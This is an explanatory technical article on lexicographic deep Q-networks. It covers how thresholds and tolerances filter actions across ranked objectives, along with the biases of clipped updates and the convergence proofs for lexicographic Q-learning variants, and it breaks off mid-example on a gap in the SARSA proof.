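# Lexicographic deep Q-networks and the role of tolerance in their convergence

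## Ranked objectives, Q-learning and deep Q-networks

A lexicographic deep Q-network is a reinforcement-learning method for tasks that have several objectives in a fixed order of importance. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most methods assume a single reward, but a lexicographic method learns a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. To choose an action, it keeps those that are best or nearly best for the first objective, then keeps the ones among them that are best or nearly best for the second, and so on down the list. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only between words with the same first letter.

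The tolerance is how far an action's estimated value can fall below the best and still count as "nearly best". The designer has to set this number, and the choice matters because the agent compares estimates, which contain errors. If the tolerance is too small, noise in the estimates for the first objective decides the action, and the other objectives have no effect. If it is too large, the agent gives up real value on the first objective. The proofs that the method learns the right behaviour hold only for tolerances within a certain range.

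### Decision processes and Q-learning

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much.

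A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its overall value J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a random starting state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest J. The Q-value of an action a in state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes a in s and follows π from then on.

q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · v(s′) ]

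Here E is the expected value and v(s′) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from the next state onward. An agent that knows the Q-values of an optimal policy can act optimally without planning, by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

The agent does not know them, and usually does not know the transition probabilities either. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in the 1980s, estimates the Q-values from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action (capital Q for the estimate, small q for the truth), and after every step it corrects one entry:

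Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) is the target. Suppose the current entry is 4, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 5 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 5.5, and with α = 0.1 the entry moves from 4 to 4.15. The target contains an estimate, which is called bootstrapping, so an error in one state's entry spreads to the entries for states that lead to that state.

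### Deep Q-networks and overestimation

A table of Q-values does not work when the state is a camera image or a screen of pixels, because the agent will almost never see the same state twice. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes a state as input and outputs one Q-value per action, and training adjusts its weights so that its output for the action taken moves towards the Q-learning target. A replay buffer and a target network make this work in practice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015). The replay buffer stores the agent's recent transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and the agent trains on random samples from it. The target network is a copy of the main network that supplies the Q-values inside the target. It stays frozen for a long stretch of training and then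 copies the main network's current weights. Without it, every update to the main network would also shift the target.

The maximum inside the target tends to be too high, because the highest estimate is often one that erred upwards. If all m actions in a state have the same true value and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the maximum exceeds that value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.5 with three actions and about 0.82 with ten. The effect does not require random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the true values are equal and the errors sum to zero across the actions, with a mean squared error of C, the maximum still exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). They also fitted polynomials to exact samples of a known value function, one curve for each of ten actions, and the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere.

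The same team compared DQN's value estimates in six Atari games with the discounted reward that its learned policy collected. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly so, and in the two games with the most extreme overestimates, the agent's scores fell as the overestimation began.

Double Q-learning corrects this by splitting the maximum into two jobs. The agent keeps two sets of Q-values, A and B, and trains them on different experiences. To update A, it uses A to choose the best next action and B to value that action:

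target = r + γ · Q_B(s′, argmax_a′ Q_A(s′, a′))

If Q-function A overrates an action by chance, Q-function B probably does not overrate the same one. Double DQN applies this idea with little extra computation by having the main network choose the action and the target network value it. This only partly corrects the overestimation, because the target network is an older copy of the main network and shares many of its errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead trained two Q-functions to value each other's chosen actions. This method beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and reduced overestimation further.

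Overestimating every action's value by the same amount does no harm, because the order of the actions stays the same, but errors that differ between actions can change that order. An agent with ranked objectives compares actions once for each objective, so it has more comparisons to get wrong.

### Several objectives in order

A decision process with several objectives has the same states, actions and transitions as an ordinary one, but it has m reward functions R₁, …, R_m, each with its own discount factor. Every policy π therefore has m overall values, J₁(π), …, J_m(π), and every action in a given state has m Q-values. Usually no single policy is best on all m objectives, so choosing a policy requires a rule for combining the objectives.

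The lexicographic rule compares two policies on the first objective, and on the second only if they tie on the first. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the best policies under this rule by narrowing the set of all policies, Π₀, one objective at a time. The set Π₁ contains the members of Π₀ with the highest J₁, Π₂ contains the members of Π₁ with the highest J₂, and so on up to Π_m. The policies in Π_m are lexicographically optimal. Their motivating example is Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must obey orders, but not an order that would harm a human, however urgent it is.

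This definition applies to whole policies, while a Q-learning agent chooses one action at a time. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) connects the two by proving that, in a finite process with discount factors below 1, a policy is lexicographically optimal from every starting state exactly when, in each state, it takes actions whose list of optimal Q-values ranks highest in lexicographic order. A deterministic policy of this kind always exists. By contrast, in the better-known constrained decision process, where the agent maximises one reward while keeping another within a limit, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

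So a single state is enough for an example. This one has three actions and two objectives, with safety ranked above speed. For comparison, the last two columns show the sum of the two values, with safety weighted by 10 or 30.

| Action | Safety | Speed | 10 × safety + speed | 30 × safety + speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −0.10 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| C | −0.30 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

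Strict ranking picks B. The safety comparison removes C, no matter how fast it is. Speed then decides between A and B, but only because they are equally safe.

### Why rank objectives instead of adding them

The obvious alternative is a weighted sum, which has the large practical advantage of reducing the task to an ordinary decision process that any standard algorithm can handle. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that, with linear weights, one can treat the weighted sum as a new single reward and leave the rest of the problem unchanged.

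The drawback is that a weight sets how much speed can make up for a loss of safety. In the table, C scores highest at a weight of 10 and B at a weight of 30, with the switch at 20. If C's speed were 90 instead of 9, the switch would come at 425. A designer who wants safety to come first must therefore know in advance how large the speed values can get, but in reinforcement learning the environment is usually unknown when the designer writes the reward.

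With that knowledge, a large enough weight does find the right optimum. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this in a proof about linear programmes, which maximise a linear function over a region with flat sides. Such a region has finitely many corners, so each objective has a smallest nonzero difference between its values at the corners, and the weights can be made large enough that lower objectives never outweigh a difference in a higher one.

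Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no single reward function, including any weighted sum of the original rewards, reproduces the whole lexicographic ranking of policies, except in degenerate cases such as two objectives that always agree or always oppose each other. They also prove that if any single reward function ranks all policies as a multi-objective rule does, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

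The table shows why. Suppose safety has a weight of 1,000, far more than B needs to rank first. A policy that takes C 1% of the time and B otherwise has an expected safety of −0.102 and an expected speed of 5.04, for a weighted total of −96.96. Action A totals −98, so the weighted sum ranks it below the mixture, while the lexicographic order ranks it above because it is safer. With a larger weight, the same error occurs for a policy that takes C less often, because the difference in safety between policies can be arbitrarily small.

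B still comes out on top in this example, and Skalse and Abate point out that for any fixed deterministic policy, some single reward makes it optimal. The theorem concerns the full ranking of policies, which matters to them because training in a complex environment seldom reaches the optimum, so the reward must also order the imperfect policies correctly. That seems right to me, but the case against weights is then about learning in practice, and a designer with a small, fully known problem can ignore it.

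Shakerinava and colleagues start from preferences. Classical expected-utility theory assumes four axioms about how a person compares lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) and derives a single number, or utility, for each outcome, such that the person maximises expected utility. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that if lottery p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity the other three axioms still yield expected utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers, and the lists are compared lexicographically.

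The 2025 paper adds a condition, called Safety First, under which continuity fails. Under this condition, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. If the better of two safe lotteries is mixed with this unsafe outcome, the mixture is worse than the lesser lottery when the unsafe outcome has any chance of occurring, and better when it has none. No mixture is therefore exactly as good as the lesser one. Representing such preferences takes two numbers. The person first compares the probability of safety, and compares the expected utility of the safe outcomes only when those probabilities are equal.

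A strict ranking may not be reasonable, since someone who ranks safety above speed would accept any loss of speed for the slightest gain in safety. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that ranked objectives suit only cases where no trade between objectives is acceptable, and that such cases may be uncommon.

### Near ties

Strict ranking also has a simpler problem, because learned values almost never tie. Suppose the agent's estimates of safety are −0.099 for A and −0.101 for B, when the true value of both is −0.10. Strict ranking then picks A and gives up three units of speed solely because of estimation error. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a paper on autonomous driving that shares its main title with the axiomatic one, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) describe how a car can stay where it is because its policy ranks a negligible gain in clearance above real progress. They also reject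 weighted sums for driving, since these often produce policies that violate safety constraints.

To handle the near tie, the agent can use a tolerance. It keeps every action whose estimated safety is within that margin of the best, and speed decides only among those actions. At a tolerance of 0.05, the agent keeps A and B and chooses B for its speed. The exact values in the table give the same result. At a tolerance of 0.25, the agent would also keep C, and would choose it. A useful tolerance here is above 0.002, the difference between the two faulty estimates, and below 0.20, the true gap between B and C. Some older methods use a fixed safety threshold instead of a margin below the best, and treat all actions that reach it as equally good.

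## From fixed thresholds to a tolerance below the best action

The fixed threshold dates from 1998, when *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, by Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, extended Q-learning to ranked objectives. Their example is a hungry ass halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other, so it stays in the middle and starves. They propose a compromise in which the ass eats at least enough to survive and, subject to that, loses as few plates as possible. Food is the first objective, but the survival level is a fixed threshold, and eating more than that adds no value.

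To express this, they clip the value of the first objective, so that any amount above a threshold T counts as T. Two policies that both keep the ass alive then tie exactly, even if one provides much more food, so they are ranked by the number of stolen plates.

### The clipped update

The 1998 method clips inside the equation that defines the Q-values. In the form that later papers discuss, the equation is

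Q(s, a) = min( T, E[ r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ] )

The maximum here is restricted to the admissible actions, those that the higher objectives have not removed. For the first objective, all actions are admissible. For a lower objective, the restriction matters because the agent will not take the removed actions. In the earlier table of three actions, the safety comparison removes action C, so a speed estimate that includes C would be 9 when the agent can get only 5. Gabor and colleagues already call the unrestricted maximum an error.

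Their original equation has a second minimum around the discounted future value, which makes no difference under their assumptions of a positive threshold and non-negative rewards. Their experiments used tic-tac-toe, with winning ranked above finishing quickly, and outcomes in that setting tie often enough without a threshold.

### Four objections to clipping

In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) wanted to combine ranked objectives with a DQN and gave four reasons for not using the clipped update. They did not train a clipped network for comparison, so these reasons rest on argument rather than measurement.

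The first objection is that the update treats an inequality as an equality. The designer wants the true Q-value clipped once, at the end, but the update clips at every step and discards any part of the next state's value above the threshold. It can therefore score a move below the threshold when the move's true value is above it. Suppose a reward of 1 lies at the end of a corridor, with no reward on the way, a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5. The last move is worth 1, which clips to 0.5. The move before it is worth 0.9, which should also clip to 0.5, but the update gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. One move earlier, the true value is 0.81 and the update gives 0.405.

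Gabor and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the clipped value and concede that it may lose optimal solutions. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show the consequence in a maze where the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. Only the moves that enter the goal can reach the threshold. Everywhere else, the agent chooses by the first objective alone and ignores the bad tiles. Removing the discount does not help, because every move then reaches the threshold and the agent has no reason to go to the goal.

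Learning from samples adds another error. The equation clips an average over possible next states, but a Q-learning agent sees one next state at a time, so it clips each target before averaging. Suppose an action yields either 10 units of food or 2, with equal chance, and then the episode ends. The average is 6, which is above a threshold of 5. The clipped targets are 5 and 2, which average 3.5, below the threshold. More data does not help, because an average of clipped values can never exceed the clipped average. Li and Czarnecki compare this downward bias with the upward bias that the maximum introduces in a DQN.

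The third objection concerns noise in the network. Take a safety objective with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a threshold T between −1 and 0. In a safe state, the clipped value of a safe action should be exactly T. Let M be the network's highest estimate among the admissible actions in the next state. The target is min(T, γM), which equals T only if

γM ≥ T, or M ≥ T/γ

If the next state is safe too, the correct value of M is T. The network can therefore undershoot by at most

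T − T/γ = (1 − 1/γ) · T

For a threshold of −0.2, this margin is about 0.022 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.002 at 0.99. An agent that has to look far ahead needs a discount factor close to 1, which leaves almost no room for error. In the corridor, where the threshold is positive, the margin is negative (−0.056) because the target is wrong even without noise.

Overestimates and underestimates do not cancel, because the clip removes only errors that are too high. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the estimate for the next state alternates between 0.05 too high and 0.05 too low, the targets alternate between −0.2 and −0.2475 and average about −0.224. A high discount factor also carries an error further back. If the best estimate in a state is −0.25 instead of −0.2, and the states before it offer no better action, the targets are wrong for the two preceding states at a discount factor of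 0.9 and for the 22 preceding states at 0.99.

The argument is weaker when several actions are safe, because M is too low only if the estimates for all of them are too low. With three safe actions and independent errors that are equally likely to be high or low, this happens one time in eight. But errors within one state are often correlated, so the network may underestimate every safe action at once.

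Finally, Li and Czarnecki doubt that a fixed threshold makes sense for a DQN. A DQN is not guaranteed to converge to the true Q-values, and they report that the learned values are very inaccurate in practice. An error that shifts every action's value equally preserves the actions' order but moves all their values relative to a fixed threshold. The three actions in the earlier table illustrate this, with true safety values of −0.10 for A and B and −0.30 for C.

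| Error in all three estimates | Actions at or above a threshold of −0.20 | Actions within a tolerance of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | none | A, B |
| 0 | A, B | A, B |
| +0.15 | A, B, C | A, B |

If the network underestimates every action's safety by too much, no action meets the threshold. The agent then picks the action with the highest safety estimate, so noise determines whether it picks A or B. If the network overestimates safety by too much, C meets the threshold and is chosen because it is faster. A tolerance below the best action's estimate is unaffected by errors that shift all the estimates equally, but not by errors that differ between actions.

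### Learning the unclipped value

Li and Czarnecki observe that the clip has only one purpose, which is to make all sufficiently good actions count as equal. That matters when the agent compares actions, so there is no need to build it into the learned values. Their agent learns an ordinary, unclipped Q-value for each objective i:

Q_i(s, a) ← Q_i(s, a) + α · [ r_i + γ_i · max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a) ]

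The update differs from standard Q-learning only in that a′ ranges over A_(i−1)(s′), the actions that remain in the next state after filtering by objectives 1 to i − 1. For the first objective, this set contains every action, so the update is standard Q-learning.

*gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) learns this way but still uses fixed thresholds. Its network takes the thresholds as an extra input, so a user can change them after training. If no action in the next state meets the higher thresholds, the target uses the action the agent would choose there.

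Dornheim also describes an earlier variant by Vamplew and colleagues, which learns unclipped values but takes the maximum over all actions, as if each objective were the only one. It therefore overestimates the values of lower objectives. The variant can still learn good policies with a table, but Dornheim found that this bias was severely damaging when one network had to cover many thresholds. Unclipping the values is therefore not enough without the restricted maximum.

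Dornheim's method avoids the errors that come from clipping inside the update, but a fixed level is still unreliable when the learned values are off. Li and Czarnecki therefore replace the threshold as well. An action passes the filter for objective i if

Q_i(s, a) ≥ max_a′ Q_i(s, a′) − τ_i

where a and a′ both come from A_(i−1)(s) and τ_i is the tolerance. The cut-off now moves with the estimates. Li and Czarnecki write the tolerance as a negative number and add it, while Li (2019), in *Autonomous Driving*, uses the positive form given here. At least one action always passes, because the best action is within any tolerance of itself.

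The filter comes from *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), which presents a planning method that assumes known transition probabilities. They introduced the filter because a strict ranking is too rigid, for example when accepting a tiny risk would greatly reduce cost. They tested the method on a car that can drive itself on some roads, with a driver who wants a short trip and little manual driving. For a tired driver, the planner puts self-driving roads first and allows no tolerance. For a rested driver, it puts travel time first, perhaps with some tolerance so that the route can include more self-driving roads.

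Wray and colleagues start from the total loss the designer will accept on an objective and multiply it by (1 − γ) to get the tolerance for a single action. This keeps losses over many steps within the total. Li and Czarnecki set the tolerance per action directly.

### Choosing an action and exploring

Li and Czarnecki's agent chooses an action as follows.

1. Start with A₀, the set of all actions in the current state.
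2. For objective 1, find the highest Q₁ in A₀ and keep the actions within τ₁ of it. These form A₁.
3. For objective 2, find the highest Q₂ in A₁ and keep the actions within τ₂ of it. These form A₂. Continue in the same way down to the last objective, k.
4. Pick an action at random from A_k.

During training, the agent can select one objective to explore at each step. If it selects objective i, it stops before applying that objective's filter and picks at random from A_(i−1), so the lower objectives do not affect the choice of action.

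With the table's three actions and a safety tolerance of 0.05, an agent that explores speed picks A or B at random. If it explores safety, it picks any of the three.

A car that acts at random will probably crash before it reaches an intersection, so it may never learn the traffic rules that apply there. Exploring one objective at a time addresses this problem. If safety ranks above traffic rules, the car can try different behaviour at the intersection using only actions that the safety filter accepts. This helps only once the safety estimates are reasonably good, because early in training the filter uses an untrained network and may accept unsafe actions.

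Only sets of actions pass between the objectives, so a hand-written rule can replace a learned objective. In Li and Czarnecki's driving experiment, such a rule ranks first and removes impossible lane changes before the safety network filters the remaining actions.

### What a designer has to specify

A threshold expresses a requirement of the form "at least this safe", and a tolerance one of the form "at most this much worse than the safest". Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with a traveller who needs to arrive in 30 minutes and another who will accept a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest. (Li and Czarnecki's tolerance is a fixed amount, not a percentage.)

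To choose a useful threshold, a designer has to know roughly what is achievable. If the fastest trip takes 40 minutes, no route meets a 30-minute limit, and the agent minimises time and ignores everything else. If the fastest trip takes 10 minutes, the agent can take up to 20 minutes longer to improve lower-priority objectives. A tolerance of 5 minutes above the fastest trip allows 45 minutes in the first case and 15 in the second. A tolerance is therefore easier to choose when the designer does not know the environment in advance.

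A tolerance below the best action is a poor substitute for a fixed threshold when the designer wants a fixed level. Suppose safety values are roughly minus the probability of a collision and the tolerance is 0.2. On a quiet road, where the safest action has a value of −0.05, the agent accepts any action down to −0.25. In an emergency, where the safest action has a value of −0.60, it accepts any action down to −0.80 and chooses among them by speed. A fixed threshold of −0.2 would leave only the safest action in the emergency, which is surely what most designers would want.

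But a threshold in a Q-learning agent does not reliably enforce a level either, because the agent applies it in each state only to the rewards still to come. Twenty minutes into a trip, a 30-minute threshold still permits a route with 30 minutes to go, unless the state includes the time already spent. Tercan and Prabhu cite Vamplew and colleagues' earlier finding that threshold methods fail for this reason when the agent receives rewards for the thresholded objective before the end of an episode.

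A policy can also be unacceptable even if it chooses an acceptable action in every state. Li gives an example with a discount factor of 0.9, in which an agent can stay where it is for a reward of −1, leave for a reward of −10, or leave for a reward of 0. Staying once and then leaving for 0 is worth −1, so a tolerance of 2 permits staying but rules out the −10 exit. However, an agent that stays forever receives a discounted total of −10, the same as if it had taken that exit.

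A threshold of −2 on unclipped values has the same flaw, but the clipped update avoids it. Clipping values the next state at no more than −2, so staying scores −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8 and fails. These low estimates made good moves fail in the corridor, but they are useful here. If the values are exact, an action that reaches the threshold under the clipped update still meets it when all the agent's later choices are merely acceptable. Li and Czarnecki's change removes this protection along with the biases of clipping.

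Tercan and Prabhu say that a tolerance also leads to contradictory requirements in the maze, but they don't show the calculation. Suppose the goal is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent can reach the goal in two moves across a bad tile or in four moves by a detour. The first move across the tile is worth 0.9 and the first move of the detour is worth 0.729, so the tolerance must be at least 0.171 to permit the detour. When the agent is next to the goal, entering is worth 1, and bumping into a wall and entering one step later is worth 0.9, so a tolerance of 0.171 also permits bumping into the wall. Since standing still touches no bad tiles, the second objective gives the agent no reason to enter the goal, and it may wait there forever.

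For designers who need absolute levels, Tercan and Prabhu point to constrained decision processes. These do not rank their constraints, but the ranking matters only when the agent cannot meet them all. The designer can therefore start with the most important constraint and add the others in order of importance until the set becomes infeasible. With K objectives, this means solving up to about K constrained problems, or fewer with a binary search. Tercan and Prabhu's alternative adjusts the policy directly instead of learning Q-values. In a maze with a goal to reach and bad tiles to avoid, it found a policy with a 90% success rate in 4 of 10 runs.

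## Tabular lexicographic Q-learning and its convergence proof

Li and Czarnecki noted that once the higher-priority objectives have converged, the update for the next one is ordinary Q-learning in a process whose available actions depend on the state. Skalse and colleagues base their convergence proof on the same idea. Their agent keeps one table of Q-values per objective and uses the same filter and restricted maximum as Li and Czarnecki's.

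### One step of the algorithm

In state s, with m objectives, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. With probability ε, pick any action at random and go to step 3.
2. Otherwise, filter the actions by objectives 1 to m in turn, with one tolerance τ for all of them, and pick at random from the remaining set, A_m(s).
3. Take the chosen action a, and observe the next state s′ and one reward r_i for each objective.
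4. For every objective i, move the entry Q_i(s, a) towards the target r_i + γ_i · max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′), where a′ ranges over A_(i−1)(s′), the actions that pass the first i − 1 filters in s′.

Skalse and colleagues call the choice rule in steps 1 and 2 lexicographic ε-greedy. Other choice rules work as long as the probability of picking from A_m(s) tends to 1.

The exploration probability ε has to fall to zero so that the agent eventually obeys the filters, but its sum over all steps has to be infinite. If ε is 1/t at step t, the agent makes only about 14 random choices in its first million steps, but it never stops making them. These choices ignore the safety filter, so Skalse and colleagues promise safety only for the final policy and not during learning.

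Step 2 also applies the tolerance to the last objective, which serves no purpose because no lower objective can benefit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the same kind of filter but sets the tolerance to zero for the last objective. Both versions end up choosing optimal actions if the tolerance is as small as the convergence theorem requires, but with a larger tolerance, only the second avoids needless losses on the last objective.

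### One tolerance for choosing and one for updating

The algorithm uses the tolerance in step 2 to determine which actions the agent may take now, and in step 4 to determine which actions count in the value of the next state. The paper's main text uses one constant for both steps, while the supplement allows a different tolerance for each.

If the tolerances for choosing and updating differ, the learned values can be wrong. In the earlier example, a state has three actions, A, B and C, with safety values of −0.10, −0.10 and −0.30 and speed values of 2, 5 and 9. Suppose a preceding state has a single action, which leads to this one with no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.05 for choosing, the agent picks B in the three-action state, so the preceding state's speed value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. But if the tolerance for updating is 0.25, the update also counts C, and the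 preceding state's speed entry settles at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent would then enter the preceding state expecting a speed value of 8.1 but get only 4.5.

In the supplement, both tolerances may vary with the state, the objective, the time and the current tables, as long as they stay positive and approach a limit. Skalse and colleagues suggest that designers who do not know the scale of the rewards make the tolerance proportional to the best action's value. This rule is risky for a safety objective with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. In a state where the agent can avoid every collision, the best value is 0, so the tolerance shrinks to zero as the estimates improve, which leaves no margin for noise in the states where many actions are equally safe.

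### SARSA, Expected SARSA and double Q-learning

The same scheme works with other update rules. SARSA (short for state, action, reward, state, action) replaces the maximum in step 4 with Q_i(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. Expected SARSA uses the average of Q_i(s′, a′) over the agent's current action probabilities. Neither needs a separate tolerance for updating, because the filters already constrain the agent's choices.

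Both rules include exploratory actions in their value estimates. If ε is 0.1 and the agent otherwise picks B in the three-action state, Expected SARSA estimates the safety value of that state as 0.9 × (−0.10) + 0.1 × (−0.167), or about −0.107. The correct value is −0.10, and the difference disappears as ε falls to zero.

Lexicographic double Q-learning keeps two tables for each objective and chooses at random, with equal probability, which to update at every step. The target is the same as in ordinary double Q-learning, except that the best next action must come from A_(i−1)(s′). The agent chooses actions using the average of the two tables.

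### The conditions of the convergence theorem

Theorem 1 of the paper covers lexicographic Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA. As the published version by Skalse and colleagues states it, the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if five conditions hold:

1. The sets of states and actions are finite.
2. All rewards are bounded.
3. Either every discount factor is below 1, or every policy reaches a terminal state with probability one.
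4. For every state and action, the learning rates α_t lie between 0 and 1 and, with probability one, satisfy Σ α_t = ∞ and Σ α_t² < ∞.
5. The tolerance satisfies 0 < τ < min |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a′)|, where the minimum is over all objectives i, all states s and all pairs of different actions a and a′.

Ordinary Q-learning also needs the first four conditions. Finiteness lets the agent visit every table entry repeatedly, and bounded rewards limit the noise in the targets. The third condition makes errors shrink as they pass from one state to the one before it.

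The learning rates for each entry must sum to infinity so that they can correct any initial error, but they must also fall fast enough for the noise to average out. A rate of 1/n at an entry's n-th update meets both requirements and makes the entry the plain average of its targets. A constant rate of 0.1 fails the second requirement, so the entry keeps fluctuating. A rate of 1/(n + 1)² fails the first, so the entry's initial value always keeps at least half its weight. The infinite sum also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

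Only the fifth condition is specific to ranked objectives. It ensures that, once the estimates are accurate, the filter keeps the actions that truly tie for best and removes the rest.

### The lemma behind the proof

The proof follows the error in a table rather than the table itself. Let D_t(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a) be the error of an entry at time t, where q_i is the true value under a lexicographically optimal policy. Subtracting q_i(s, a) from both sides of the update gives

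D_(t+1)(s, a) = (1 − α_t) · D_t(s, a) + α_t · F_t(s, a)

F_t(s, a) = r_i + γ_i · v_i(s′) − q_i(s, a)

Here v_i(s′) is the update rule's estimate of the next state's value. In lexicographic Q-learning, this estimate is the restricted maximum. F_t is therefore the error in the target, and each update moves an entry's error part of the way towards F_t.

A lemma from stochastic approximation, the theory of estimates that follow noisy targets, gives conditions under which D_t goes to zero with probability one. Besides a finite table and suitable learning rates, it requires two bounds:

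Var[F_t] ≤ K · (1 + κ‖D_t‖)²

‖E[F_t]‖ ≤ κ‖D_t‖ + c_t

The double bars stand for the largest absolute error in the table, K and κ are constants with κ below 1, and c_t is an extra error that must go to zero. The expectation and variance are conditional on what has happened so far. The first bound limits the noise, and the second requires the targets to be more accurate, on average, than the current table.

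For example, suppose κ is 0.9, c_t is zero and no entry is off by more than 10. The targets are then off by at most 9 on average, so the entries move to within about 9 of their true values. After that the targets are off by at most 8.1 on average, and the errors keep shrinking toward zero. If c_t stayed at some level c, this argument would only show that the errors shrink to c/(1 − κ), or 10c here.

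### The induction over objectives

For the first objective there is no filter, so the update is ordinary Q-learning. The expected reward is the same in the target and in the true value, which leaves

E[F_t(s, a)] = γ₁ · E[ max_a′ Q₁(s′, a′) − max_a′ q₁(s′, a′) ]

If two lists of numbers differ by at most x in every position, their maxima also differ by at most x. The expected error of the target is therefore at most γ₁‖D_t‖, which is the second bound with κ = γ₁ and c_t = 0. The lemma applies, so the first table converges to the true values.

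For the second objective, the estimated and true values are both maxima over restricted sets of actions, and the argument about two lists works only if those sets are the same. In the earlier example, suppose the speed table is exact but the safety filter still allows C. The target for the state before the choice is then 8.1 instead of 4.5, and the filter causes the entire error of 3.6. The proof includes such errors in c_t and has to show that they go to zero.

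They do, because the safety table has already converged. With a tolerance of 0.05, the filter selects the correct actions once every safety estimate is within 0.025 of the truth. The estimates for A and B then differ by less than 0.05, so both pass, and the estimate for C is at least 0.15 below the best, so C fails. From then on, c_t is zero, and the speed table learns by ordinary Q-learning in a process that offers only A and B in this state. The lemma then applies with κ = γ₂.

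Errors that entered the speed table before then do not matter in the long run. Suppose the learning rate is 1/n, the first 100 targets for the earlier state were 8.1, and all later ones are 4.5. The entry is 4.86 after 1,000 updates and 4.536 after 10,000. The agent still tries C occasionally, so C's speed entry also converges, but it no longer affects any target.

The same step then applies to the third objective and each one after it. When all the tables have converged, the filters leave only lexicographically optimal actions.

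The proof shows that the filter eventually becomes correct, but it does not bound how long this takes. The agent also cannot tell when the filter has become correct, because that would require knowing the true values. A lower-priority objective may therefore train on wrong targets for a long time, especially if several noisy filters are applied before it.

In practice all the tables learn at once, and Skalse and colleagues measured how much extra objectives slow learning. They generated random decision processes with 256 or 512 states, four actions and varying numbers of rewards, with 30 processes per trial, and counted the episodes until the average reward settled. The count grew more slowly than the number of rewards. This is encouraging about speed, but a stable average reward doesn't mean the policy is lexicographically optimal.

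### Tasks without discounting

When a discount factor equals 1, the proof cannot use κ = γ and instead relies on the assumption that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. The proof sorts the states by distance from termination, so that every action has some chance of moving the agent closer. The sorting includes every state, because any states left out would each have an action that keeps the agent among them, and a policy that chose those actions would never reach a terminal state.

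The proof then measures each state's error relative to an allowance, which is larger for states further from the end. Suppose every action in a far state leads to a near state or back to the far state with equal chance, and every action in the near state ends the episode or returns to the far state with equal chance. If both states have an error of 1, the far state's target also has an error of 1, so the largest error does not shrink. But if errors are within allowances of 1 for the near state and 1.5 for the far state, the far state's target is off by at most 1.25, or 83% of its allowance, and the near state's target by at most 0.75. The largest error relative to its allowance therefore shrinks every round, with a κ of 0.83.

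### Theorem 2 and double Q-learning

Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that lexicographic double Q-learning converges under the same five conditions. This proof is shorter because it relies on the known convergence of ordinary double Q-learning. Once both tables of every higher objective have converged, the filter in each state is exact and stays exact. Learning for the next pair of tables then behaves like ordinary double Q-learning in a smaller process with only the admissible actions, starting from the tables' current values.

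The smaller process leaves out the other actions, but the agent can still try them. Q-learning and double Q-learning learn the value of the best policy however the agent chooses its actions, as long as it tries each one often enough.

### A gap in the proof for SARSA

SARSA and Expected SARSA depend on what the agent does, and for them the proof of Theorem 1 seems to have a gap. The proof assumes that the agent's next action eventually has the highest Q_i among the admissible actions, because that action has passed the filter for objective i. But the filter passes every action within τ of the best estimate, so the next action's estimate can be lower by up to τ. Accurate estimates would rule this out, since any action within τ of the best would then truly tie with it, but this step of the proof is supposed to establish that the estimates are accurate.

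An example with one objective and one state shows that the gap matters. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state, while action b gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing a forever gives a return of 10, so the true values are 10 for a and 5 for b. A tolerance of 2 is well below the difference of 5 between these values.

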